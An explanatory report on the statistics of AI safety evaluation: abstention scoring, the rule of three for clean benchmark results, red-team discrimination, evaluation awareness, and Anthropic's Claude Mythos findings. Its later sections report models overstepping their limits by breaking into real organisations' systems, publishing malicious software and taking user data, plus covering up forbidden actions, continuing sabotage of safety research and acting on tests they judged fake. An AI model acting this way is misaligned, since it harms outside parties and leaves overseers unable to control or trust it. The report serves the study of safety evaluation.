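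Current evidence suggests that models judge this poorly. Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models and describes them as "Penalty-Blind". Its penalties went up to 100 points, at which answering raises the expected score only above 99% confidence.

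Models may also respond to the mention of abstaining more than to the stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several such results. Kim and Jung found that an instruction to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. Wu and colleagues found that models refused more often as penalties grew but did not maximise their scores. The models chose better when they answered the question, estimated their confidence and weighed the odds in separate steps. Che and colleagues found that a model trained on a penalised score may learn to abstain every time.

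The errors begin before any test is scored. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained only to predict text will make some false statements even if its training data contain none, because it cannot infer arbitrary facts that it has rarely or never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training.

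Their main argument for new scores concerns what developers choose to adopt. They tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The table gives the scores out of 100 without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, penalty not stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 18 → 30 |
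| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 14 → 17 |

For all four models, developers would reject the safeguard if they went by accuracy and adopt it if they went by the penalised score. The experiment supports the modest claim that accuracy scores can discourage developers from using methods that already reduce errors. It doesn't show how models will behave in ordinary conversations, where, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely say how confident they want the model to be.

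## What a clean result on a few hundred harmful prompts proves

AdvBench, one of the most widely used safety benchmarks, consists of 520 harmful prompts. Suppose a developer sends all of them to a model and gets no harmful answers. The observed *harm rate*, the share of prompts that produce a harmful answer, is then zero. But a model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 59% chance (0.999^520) of getting the same result.

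### The rule of three

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand addressed the same problem in medicine in 1983. If each prompt independently has a chance *p* of producing a harmful answer, the chance of a clean result on *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

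*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*. For 520 prompts it gives about 0.6%, and the exact figure is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons to apply the rule whenever a report mentions no complications. For example, sixty operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to 5%.

If a service receives a million harmful requests like AdvBench's every day, the upper bound allows about 5,700 harmful answers a day. If it instead receives a million requests of every kind and one in 1,000 is harmful, the bound allows about six. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies queries by failure rate as a first approximation, and warns that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected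 failures.

The bound is a worst case, not an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in further calculations, and recommends estimates that draw on everything known about the risk. Without such knowledge, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. If all harm rates from 0 to 100% are assumed equally likely at the start, the estimate after a clean AdvBench result is about 1,900 harmful answers per million. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting assumption, gives about 960.

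A clean result also leaves a higher upper bound on the failure rate for any one kind of harm than for all of them together, because fewer prompts test it. If only 20 of the 520 prompts concerned weapons, the upper bound for weapons would be about 14%.

### How far a clean result should change beliefs

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model has either an elevated harm rate *p* or an acceptable rate half as high. The *likelihood ratio* divides the chance of a clean result in the first case by the chance in the second:

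likelihood ratio = ((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))^*n*

Multiplying the prior odds of an elevated rate by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. The table starts from even odds and shows how a clean result on 520 prompts changes them.

| Elevated harm rate | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Chance at half that rate | Likelihood ratio | New probability of the elevated rate |
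|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 6.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 43.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 | 49.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.997 | 49.9% |

The clean result is strong evidence of safety for a harm that an unsafe model commits once in 100 prompts. It cuts the odds that the model has this elevated rate nearly 14-fold. But it is almost no evidence of safety if the unsafe model's rate is 1 in 100,000, because safe and unsafe models would both nearly always pass.

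Kaur compares the unsafe model with one that has half its harm rate. That is a modest improvement, so the comparison may make benchmarks look weak. A clean result is much stronger evidence if the alternative is a model that never gives a harmful answer and the unsafe model's harm rate is 1 in 100. It then cuts the odds that the tested model is the unsafe one by a factor of 186. At a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, it still only multiplies those odds by 0.995.

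Turning the formula round gives the number of prompts needed to multiply the odds by a chosen factor *τ*, such as 0.1 for a tenfold reduction:

*n* ≈ −ln *τ* / (*p*(1 − *r*))

Here *r* is the acceptable rate divided by the elevated one, or 0.5 in Kaur's examples. The exact version of the formula gives these numbers:

| Reduction in the odds | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
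| Twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A clean result on AdvBench is therefore enough to cut the odds of a 1% harm rate at least tenfold, but not enough to halve the odds of a 0.1% harm rate. The reduction someone needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a hundredfold reduction before approving the model.

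### Where benchmarks stop being useful

The same formula gives the lowest harm rate at which a clean result can be informative. If *N* is the largest number of prompts a developer can afford, the boundary is

*p*min ≈ −ln *τ* / (*N*(1 − *r*))

With 100,000 prompts and a twofold reduction, the boundary lies at a rate of about 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Kaur does not claim that help with chemical or biological weapons is that rare, because nobody has measured those rates well.

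The limit of 100,000 prompts is an assumption. A developer who could run a million would lower the boundary to about 1 in 720,000, though writing a million prompts that differ in substance may be harder than paying to run them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to estimate such low rates without waiting for failures to appear in ordinary sampling.

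Kaur also compares a clean result with a result of exactly one harmful answer. With 520 prompts, the two are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about 1 in 750. Below that rate, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, and at 1 in 100,000 it provides 266 times as much information. The clean result is stronger evidence when the rate is higher than 1 in 750.

An unsafe model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, so seeing only one still divides the odds that the model is unsafe by almost seven. A clean result is stronger evidence of safety, carrying 1.4 times as much information as the single failure. If testers can reproduce the failure, though, it shows that the model is capable of that harm, which no number of clean results could rule out.

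### An audit of eight test sets

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used safety test sets. The calculations use no information about a set except its number of prompts, and Kaur took the harm rates from published estimates, so the audit measures the size of the sets, not their quality. It even includes XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which test for over-refusal, and SafetyBench, which consists of multiple-choice questions about safety.

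Seven of the eight sets are large enough for a clean result to rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. That takes 299 prompts, the number at which a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of a clean result. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts, and the largest set has 2,100. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would have a 73% chance of a clean result on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

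A clean AdvBench result can support the claim that a model's harm rate is low, but showing which of two fairly safe models is safer takes more data. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another has 0.5%, AdvBench should produce about five harmful answers from the first and two or three from the second, a difference that could easily arise by chance. In Kaur's simulations, AdvBench detected the difference only 23% of the time, HarmBench (400 prompts) 19% and SafetyBench 59%. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 3,679 prompts for each model.

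### Attacks that tell safe models from unsafe ones

Besides using fixed prompts, developers can test a model by *red-teaming*, in which people or programs search for ways to make it misbehave, often changing their approach after each answer. Developers usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. Kaur argues that this is the wrong measure, because a method that gets harmful answers from every model doesn't show which ones are dangerous.

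Let *q*₁ be the chance that a method gets a harmful answer from an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the chance that it gets one from an acceptable model. If the method fails in all *n* independent attempts, the likelihood ratio is ((1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀))^*n*. The table gives hypothetical examples.

| Method | Success against an unsafe model | Success against an acceptable model | Failed attempts | Reduction in the odds that the model is unsafe |
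|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 1.3-fold |
| Discriminating campaign | 90% | 10% | 1 | 9-fold |
| Undiscriminating campaign | 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6-fold |
| Campaign that breaks all models equally | 90% | 90% | any number | none |

One failed campaign of a kind that reliably distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones is stronger evidence of safety than five failed campaigns of a kind that does so poorly, even though both kinds succeed 90% of the time against unsafe models. It would take clean results on about 4,400 of the fixed prompts to provide as much evidence as that one failed campaign. Finley's critics had found the same problem with tornado warnings, where a hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

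An attempt here means a whole campaign, so an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has made one attempt. Counting it as 100 would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Measuring *q*₁ requires a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that developers often build such models but rarely report how often their methods succeed against them. Measuring *q*₀ is harder still, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable. Until developers publish both rates, the table shows what good red-teaming could achieve but not how well current red-teaming performs.

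### Are 520 prompts really 520 tests?

The rule of three and Kaur's formulas assume that each prompt is an independent trial, but many AdvBench prompts are nearly the same. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that more than 45% of them were near-identical to at least one other. At a looser similarity threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench had much less duplication, with 16% of its prompts matching another at the looser threshold.

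If a model refuses one request for a hacking tutorial, it will probably refuse a slightly reworded copy. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of correlation by dividing the sample size by the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. That is too few for the tenfold update at a 1% harm rate, and it raises the upper bound from the rule of three from 0.6% to 1.1%. If the prompts in each group of ten always gave the same result, there would be only 52 independent tests, and the bound would be almost 6%.

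These corrections are rough, and Kaur chose the correlation of 0.1 as an illustration rather than measuring it. Developers could estimate the actual correlation from their own results but almost never publish it. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that correlated questions and small samples are common in tests of language models and make the usual error bars unreliable. When there are no failures, the simplest of these error bars has zero width, which would imply that the harm rate is known exactly.

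Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and one of the four prompts produced harmful responses in about half of its samples. The card therefore gives the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is what matters to users.

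Real requests may also differ from the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This is expected, since most people don't ask for anything harmful. The relevant comparison would be with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. Without some assumption about how the test relates to real use, a clean result sets no upper bound on the rate of harm there.

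### Does a model behave the same way when tested?

The calculations also assume that a model does not behave better because it is being tested. If it does, adding prompts may not help. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model recognises the test and refuses every prompt. That model has at least a 10% chance of a clean result however long the test is, so a clean result can never cut the odds that a model is unsafe by more than a factor of ten.

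Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 35 openly available models on 200 HarmBench prompts with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original prompts. Telling them that a grader would assess the answer lowered compliance to 13.2%, as one would expect if models behave better under test. But telling them that the situation was real lowered it slightly more, to 12.2%. The models may have become more careful when the prompt suggested that the answer mattered. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model, Qwen2-7B.

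A model may also detect a test without being told. Some models write remarks such as "this appears to be a test" in their reasoning before they answer. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) identified the 5,000 neurons (units of the network) whose activity changed most when a model wrote such remarks. Holding those neurons at their usual level almost eliminated the remarks. In one model, QwQ-32B, it also made the model refuse less often.

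The written remarks accounted for only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. About half came from signals that the same neurons send directly towards refusal, so the intervention had weakened refusal itself as well as test awareness. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model had been refusing because it noticed the test, and the experiment can't show how much more often the model would comply with harmful requests outside a test.

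Other evidence is mixed too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which written remarks about being tested had little effect on openly available models' behaviour, and another in which reasoning about a test made models less likely to take covert actions. It also describes models that were trained on documents about how safety tests work and then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test. So checking a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested is not enough to show that a clean result will carry over to ordinary use.

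### Pass or fail in 210 safety benchmarks

Even a clean result that carries over doesn't show how bad the remaining failures might be. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those had a principled basis for their levels. The other 22 relied on their creators' judgement or on labels from a language model, or had no stated basis.

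Yu and colleagues searched major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, along with a preprint library, for papers with relevant keywords, and checked the abstracts by hand. They defined safety broadly, including bias and privacy. Two researchers first coded ten benchmarks independently and compared their answers to settle the definitions. The whole team then divided up the benchmarks, and a second person checked each one. They saw no new patterns after about 160 benchmarks but continued to 210 to make sure. They acknowledge that the percentages are rough guides to the field, because they stopped after new patterns ran out and did not draw a random sample.

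The review also found that 81% of the benchmarks tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, and 68% used single exchanges instead of conversations. Yu and colleagues recommend that developers state which risks a benchmark leaves out, search for new kinds of failure, and test with material from real conversations. They want developers to base severity scales on research, regulation or professional standards, and to record the exact model version, settings and grading instructions. They also recommend calling a benchmark result an "observed frequency", not a probability of harm, and adding a safety margin before applying it to real use, as engineers do for bridges.

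Another recommendation is to weight failure rates by how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with older models and four types of content: self-harm, hate, sexual content and violence. Claude 3 Opus refused 84% of all the harmful prompts in a public benchmark, and the smaller Llama 3 8B refused 71%. But Opus refused fewer of the sexual requests (69% against 80%), which are by far the most common of the four types in real conversations. Weighting reversed the ranking, with an unrefused request of these types expected in about 2.0% of conversations for Opus and 1.4% for Llama.

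The number of users also matters. In a test of mental-health conversations with simulated American teenagers, Yu and colleagues found that gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury. But far more teenagers use ChatGPT, so the researchers estimated about 46,200 such conversations a month for the OpenAI model and 2,300 for Anthropic's. The estimates depend on assumptions about how often teenagers seek this kind of help, and they do not count actual injuries.

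If a benchmark doesn't account for severity, weighting requests by frequency can make the problem worse. In the comparison of Opus and Llama, failing to refuse a request for sexual content counts as much as failing to refuse one about self-harm, and the sexual requests dominate the total because they are so common.

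## Claude Mythos: better average behaviour and a few severe incidents

A model can fail less often than its predecessor and still do more harm in total. Anthropic made this argument about its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), which reports on its abilities and safety tests, calls it the best-aligned model Anthropic had released on essentially every dimension the company could measure. (An *aligned* model acts as its developers intend.) Anthropic also thought that Mythos Preview probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any earlier release.

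Anthropic decided against a general release, largely because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave a limited group of partners access so they could use the model to defend important systems.

### Good averages and rare failures

Most of the published averages compare Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model. Testers' attempts to misuse the new model succeeded less than half as often, and it did not refuse more harmless requests. Deceptive behaviour also fell by more than half. One test simulates a difficult job on a live computer system, with time pressure and no human to ask. Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3% of cases and gave up too easily in another 0.5%, a better result than that of any earlier Claude model in the comparison.

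Many of the other scores come from an automated audit. One AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in about 2,300 sessions, drawn from some 1,150 scenarios, and a second model grades the results. Mythos Preview improved on nearly all of the audit's safety measures.

Outside testers found an exception when they gave the model transcripts in which it seemed to have already begun undermining AI safety research. An early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6.

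Anthropic's staff had been using early versions for their own work, and the company counted a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped similar jobs belonging to every other user, despite warnings to be careful. In fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions, a version of the model did something it appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic found none from the final version, but warns that the rate could be higher in settings with more opportunities for a cover-up.

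If a failure occurs once in 100,000 ordinary interactions, a tester would need about 300,000 interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the rule of three. Anthropic spent 24 hours testing the first usable version before allowing wide internal use, but those tests did not reveal the worst behaviour that staff saw later. They missed it partly because it was rare, and partly because the automated investigator could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions and the small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real use.

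### How harm can grow while failures become rarer

Anthropic explains its two claims by comparing the model to a mountain guide. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice but takes clients on harder climbs and to more remote places, which may put them in greater danger. A more capable model can likewise do more damage when it goes wrong. Users also find its methods harder to follow, and they are inclined to give it more freedom and watch it less because it is reliable.

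Expected harm is the number of uses times the chance of failure per use times the average harm per failure. If the chance of failure per use falls to a tenth, but each failure does 100 times as much harm and use grows tenfold, expected harm rises 100-fold.

| | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times as many |
| Failures per million uses | 100 | 10 | a tenth |
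| Total failures | 100 | 100 | none |
| Harm per failure | 1 | 100 | 100 times as much |
| Expected harm | 100 | 10,000 | 100 times as much |

A test that measures only the failure rate would show a tenfold improvement. Expected harm would stay at its old level only if failures became 1,000 times rarer, or one in 10 million uses. Showing with 95% confidence that a model had reached that rate would take about 30 million uses without a failure.

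Someone choosing a model for a single task can ignore the growth in total use, but the expected harm per use has still risen tenfold. Weaker supervision would raise it further. If users previously stopped 90% of failures before they did any harm and now stop only 80%, twice as many get through.

These figures are hypothetical, and Anthropic gives no figures for severity or total use. Its reported improvements on misuse and deception were somewhat better than twofold, not tenfold. When a failure rate halves, doubling use cancels the gain, even if the failures are no more severe than before. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) puts the overall risk from Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

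### Seven runs that reached real systems

The most serious incidents Anthropic disclosed that summer involved other Claude models. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI reported that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a Claude model entered a real organisation's systems. Fortune (2026) reported the news the next day.

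In August Anthropic discovered that its search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers all four incidents and seven runs.

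In each run, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. No prompt specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its public products. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

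| Model | Runs | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Explained them away |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Entered a real company's systems and took user data | Recognised the company as real but carried on |
| Internal research model | 1 | Entered an unrelated organisation's systems | Explained them away at first, then stopped |
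| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took control of an unrelated organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | Nearly always assumed the machine was part of the exercise |

The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit its exercise once the task became impossible, but another configuration error prevented it. It tried to quit seven more times during the run.

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new software to check it, and the malicious software was online for less than an hour. The company found no sign that the models coordinated with each other, hid their actions or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. This is Anthropic's own account, but it has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR, an outside evaluator, for an independent investigation.

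Dividing the number of incidents by the total number of runs or transcripts does not measure how often a model would attack real systems if it had an internet connection and a task it could not solve by permitted means. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Most of the 481 million transcripts had nothing to do with that situation, so including them lowers the rate without making the models any safer.

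The incidents also went unnoticed for up to seven months. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had a gap for evaluations, where it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample, for example, would have had about a 7% chance of including any of the seven runs.

### From operational failure to misalignment

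In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompts had told the models they had no internet access, and Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything it encountered was simulated. By September Anthropic had changed its mind and regretted relying so heavily on what the models wrote.

The new assessment identifies two faults. One is *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is *recklessness*, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. To test for bias, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly described the evidence as real at only 1% of its steps.

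Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that the systems might be real, but its actions hardly changed. It abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays. The replays are better evidence than the model's own explanations because they measure what it did. But they start partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so they don't show how often a new run would go wrong in the same way.

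They also weaken Anthropic's cautious suggestion from July that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. That suggestion drew on the internal research model, which had stopped once it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed away within ten steps in only 5.5% of cases. It might have stopped later in the others, but the original run could also have been lucky.

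### What the earlier tests had missed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, had mentioned occasional reckless actions. But on average, Mythos 5 did about as well in the alignment tests as Claude Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than all other earlier Claude models. After the incidents, Anthropic said its pre-release auditing had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

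The company then built simulated versions of the situation. In the first, the model gets a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted limits. Anthropic measured the share of 150 runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In the second, the model gets an ordinary programming or data task that it can't complete without crossing the boundary of its test environment.

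| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the boundary in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 looked about equally safe in the June tests, but in the hacking exercise Mythos 5 did serious harm about twice as often. The newest models in the table, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did serious harm in roughly 30% of runs, much less often than Mythos 5 but no less often than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. The models' safety ranking also changes with the situation. Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary in ordinary tasks, but it did serious harm in a third of the hacking runs.

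The automated investigator was actively trying to provoke harm, which probably raised these percentages. Nobody knows how often real users create such conditions, so the percentages don't estimate what the models would do in real use. Every model that did serious harm had also written that the situation was fake in some way, which was true in the simulation but not in the real incidents. Anthropic therefore treats the exact percentages and order of the models with caution.

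Mythos 5 seems to have used the idea that it was being tested to justify harmful actions. This is the opposite of the usual worry about test awareness, which is that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. A developer therefore cannot assume that test awareness always makes scores look too good.

Of the four ways an average can mislead about rare cases, the most important here was that the tests left out the situation that produced the failure. Anthropic had never before tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it later did, Mythos 5 failed in most runs. Running more of the old tests would therefore have helped little, just as ordinary weather scores did not show which model had been trained without strong cyclones.

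One problem with the tests was that their runs were too short. In one experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the limits of its task. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between, a drop that a short test would have missed.

The second problem was severity. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of both faults, but their frequency gave little idea of how much damage they could do. The automated audit does distinguish mild failures from severe ones, but its scale ends at 10, which limits how much even the worst session can raise the average. If one session in 2,300 scored 10 and all the others scored 1, the average would be 1.004. The new hacking exercise has a similar weakness, because it counts a run with a faked identity the same as one with a break-in.

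Averaging may have played a smaller part in Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 during training. One version included some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version much easier to work with, so Anthropic chose it. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training scored 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale where 1 is best. The small drop in the earlier scores may have reflected a real problem, although nobody could have distinguished it from noise at the time.

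Anthropic has since added the simulated situations to its standard tests before release. It expects that other gaps remain.

### Is "best-aligned" the right word?

Some critics had rejected Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview well before the incidents came to light. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes several of them in *Claude Mythos*, a detailed review of the system card. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, compares the model to a brilliant candidate for the civil service exams of imperial China, who would write excellent essays on Confucian ethics because working out what an examiner wants is a matter of ability. Yudkowsky would accept a claim of "new high scores on our alignment benchmarks" but not the claim that the model is aligned. His objection resembles Brier's complaint about forecasters who studied the scoring system, although a model need not intend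 to exploit the scoring, since training could simply favour answers that score well.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes further. He thinks Anthropic trained away visible warning signs without understanding their causes, and he would not call the model even slightly aligned. Drake Thomas of Anthropic replied that the card had been fairly open about how inadequate current methods would be for a superintelligent system. He disagrees that today's alignment is meaningless. Mowshowitz sides more with Soares but finds him too demanding. He thinks current alignment is at least useful, and that the tests would probably expose a severe problem in a model like Mythos Preview, though not in a more capable one that had learned to pass them.

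The incidents support Yudkowsky's distinction more than they support the fear of hidden goals. Mythos 5 did score well, but its scores did not predict what it would do in a situation outside the tests. The models seem to have been recklessly trying to complete the assigned exercise. These seven runs provide no evidence of hidden goals, though they don't rule them out, since a model that had such goals might conceal them.

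Anthropic maintains that the incidents were more severe forms of failures it already knew about, not a new kind of misalignment. Claude Fable 5 had justified price-fixing in a simulated business after calling it unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched for login details that its users had not given it. The evidence fits this explanation fairly well, but the explanation also makes the missed warning harder to excuse, because Anthropic knew what kind of failure to look for. The same fault may lead to price-fixing in a simulation or a break-in at a real company, and a record of how often the fault appears does not show which will happen next.

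## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Anthropic built its impossible hacking exercise only after Claude models had broken into real systems. Developers would prefer to know before release how often a new model will fail. But users send far more messages than any test contains, and finding no failures in a few hundred prompts is almost no evidence about failures rarer than 1 in 10,000.

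Two recent methods try to estimate these rare failures in advance. Researchers at Anthropic extrapolate from the test queries that came closest to producing harm. OpenAI has the new model respond to past conversations and counts its failures.

### Queries that almost failed

A chatbot generates its answers partly at random, so the same query can get 999 refusals and one harmful answer. A test that records one answer per query will usually miss this. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues therefore measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a sampled answer to the query shows a given unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and another with 1 in a billion will probably both pass a test, but the first is a million times more likely to produce the behaviour each time it is asked.

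These probabilities give two measures of risk for a set of queries. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability in the set. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers every query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The table shows how far apart the two can be for 10,000 queries.

| Elicitation probabilities | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
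|---|---|---|
| One query at 50%, all others at 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Every query at 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% |
| Every query at 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 1% |

In the first row, a developer could remove all the risk by finding and blocking one query. In the second row, no query is especially bad, yet a harmful answer is more likely than not.

### Extending a straight line

Suppose a developer has measured 1,000 queries and wants to know the worst-query risk among 100,000. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

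*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with *p* and spreads out the very small probabilities. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the share *S* of queries above a given score follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

The method fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. The forecast for 100,000 queries is the score at which *S* equals 1 in 100,000, converted back into a probability.

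The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a shorter record. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of only three types of distribution, whatever the individual values look like. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding *x* is

1 − exp(−e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*β*))

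where *μ* sets its location and *β* its width. When *x* is large, the inner term e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*β*) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−*ε*) is almost equal to *ε* for any tiny *ε*. The chance of exceeding *x* is then nearly e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*β*), and its logarithm is a straight line.

The theory does not show that elicitation scores are of the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues expect them to be, partly by analogy with training, where a model's prediction error tends to fall along a power law as developers use more computing power. Searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimization, so it may follow a similar law. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but evidence that the method works has to come from accurate forecasts.

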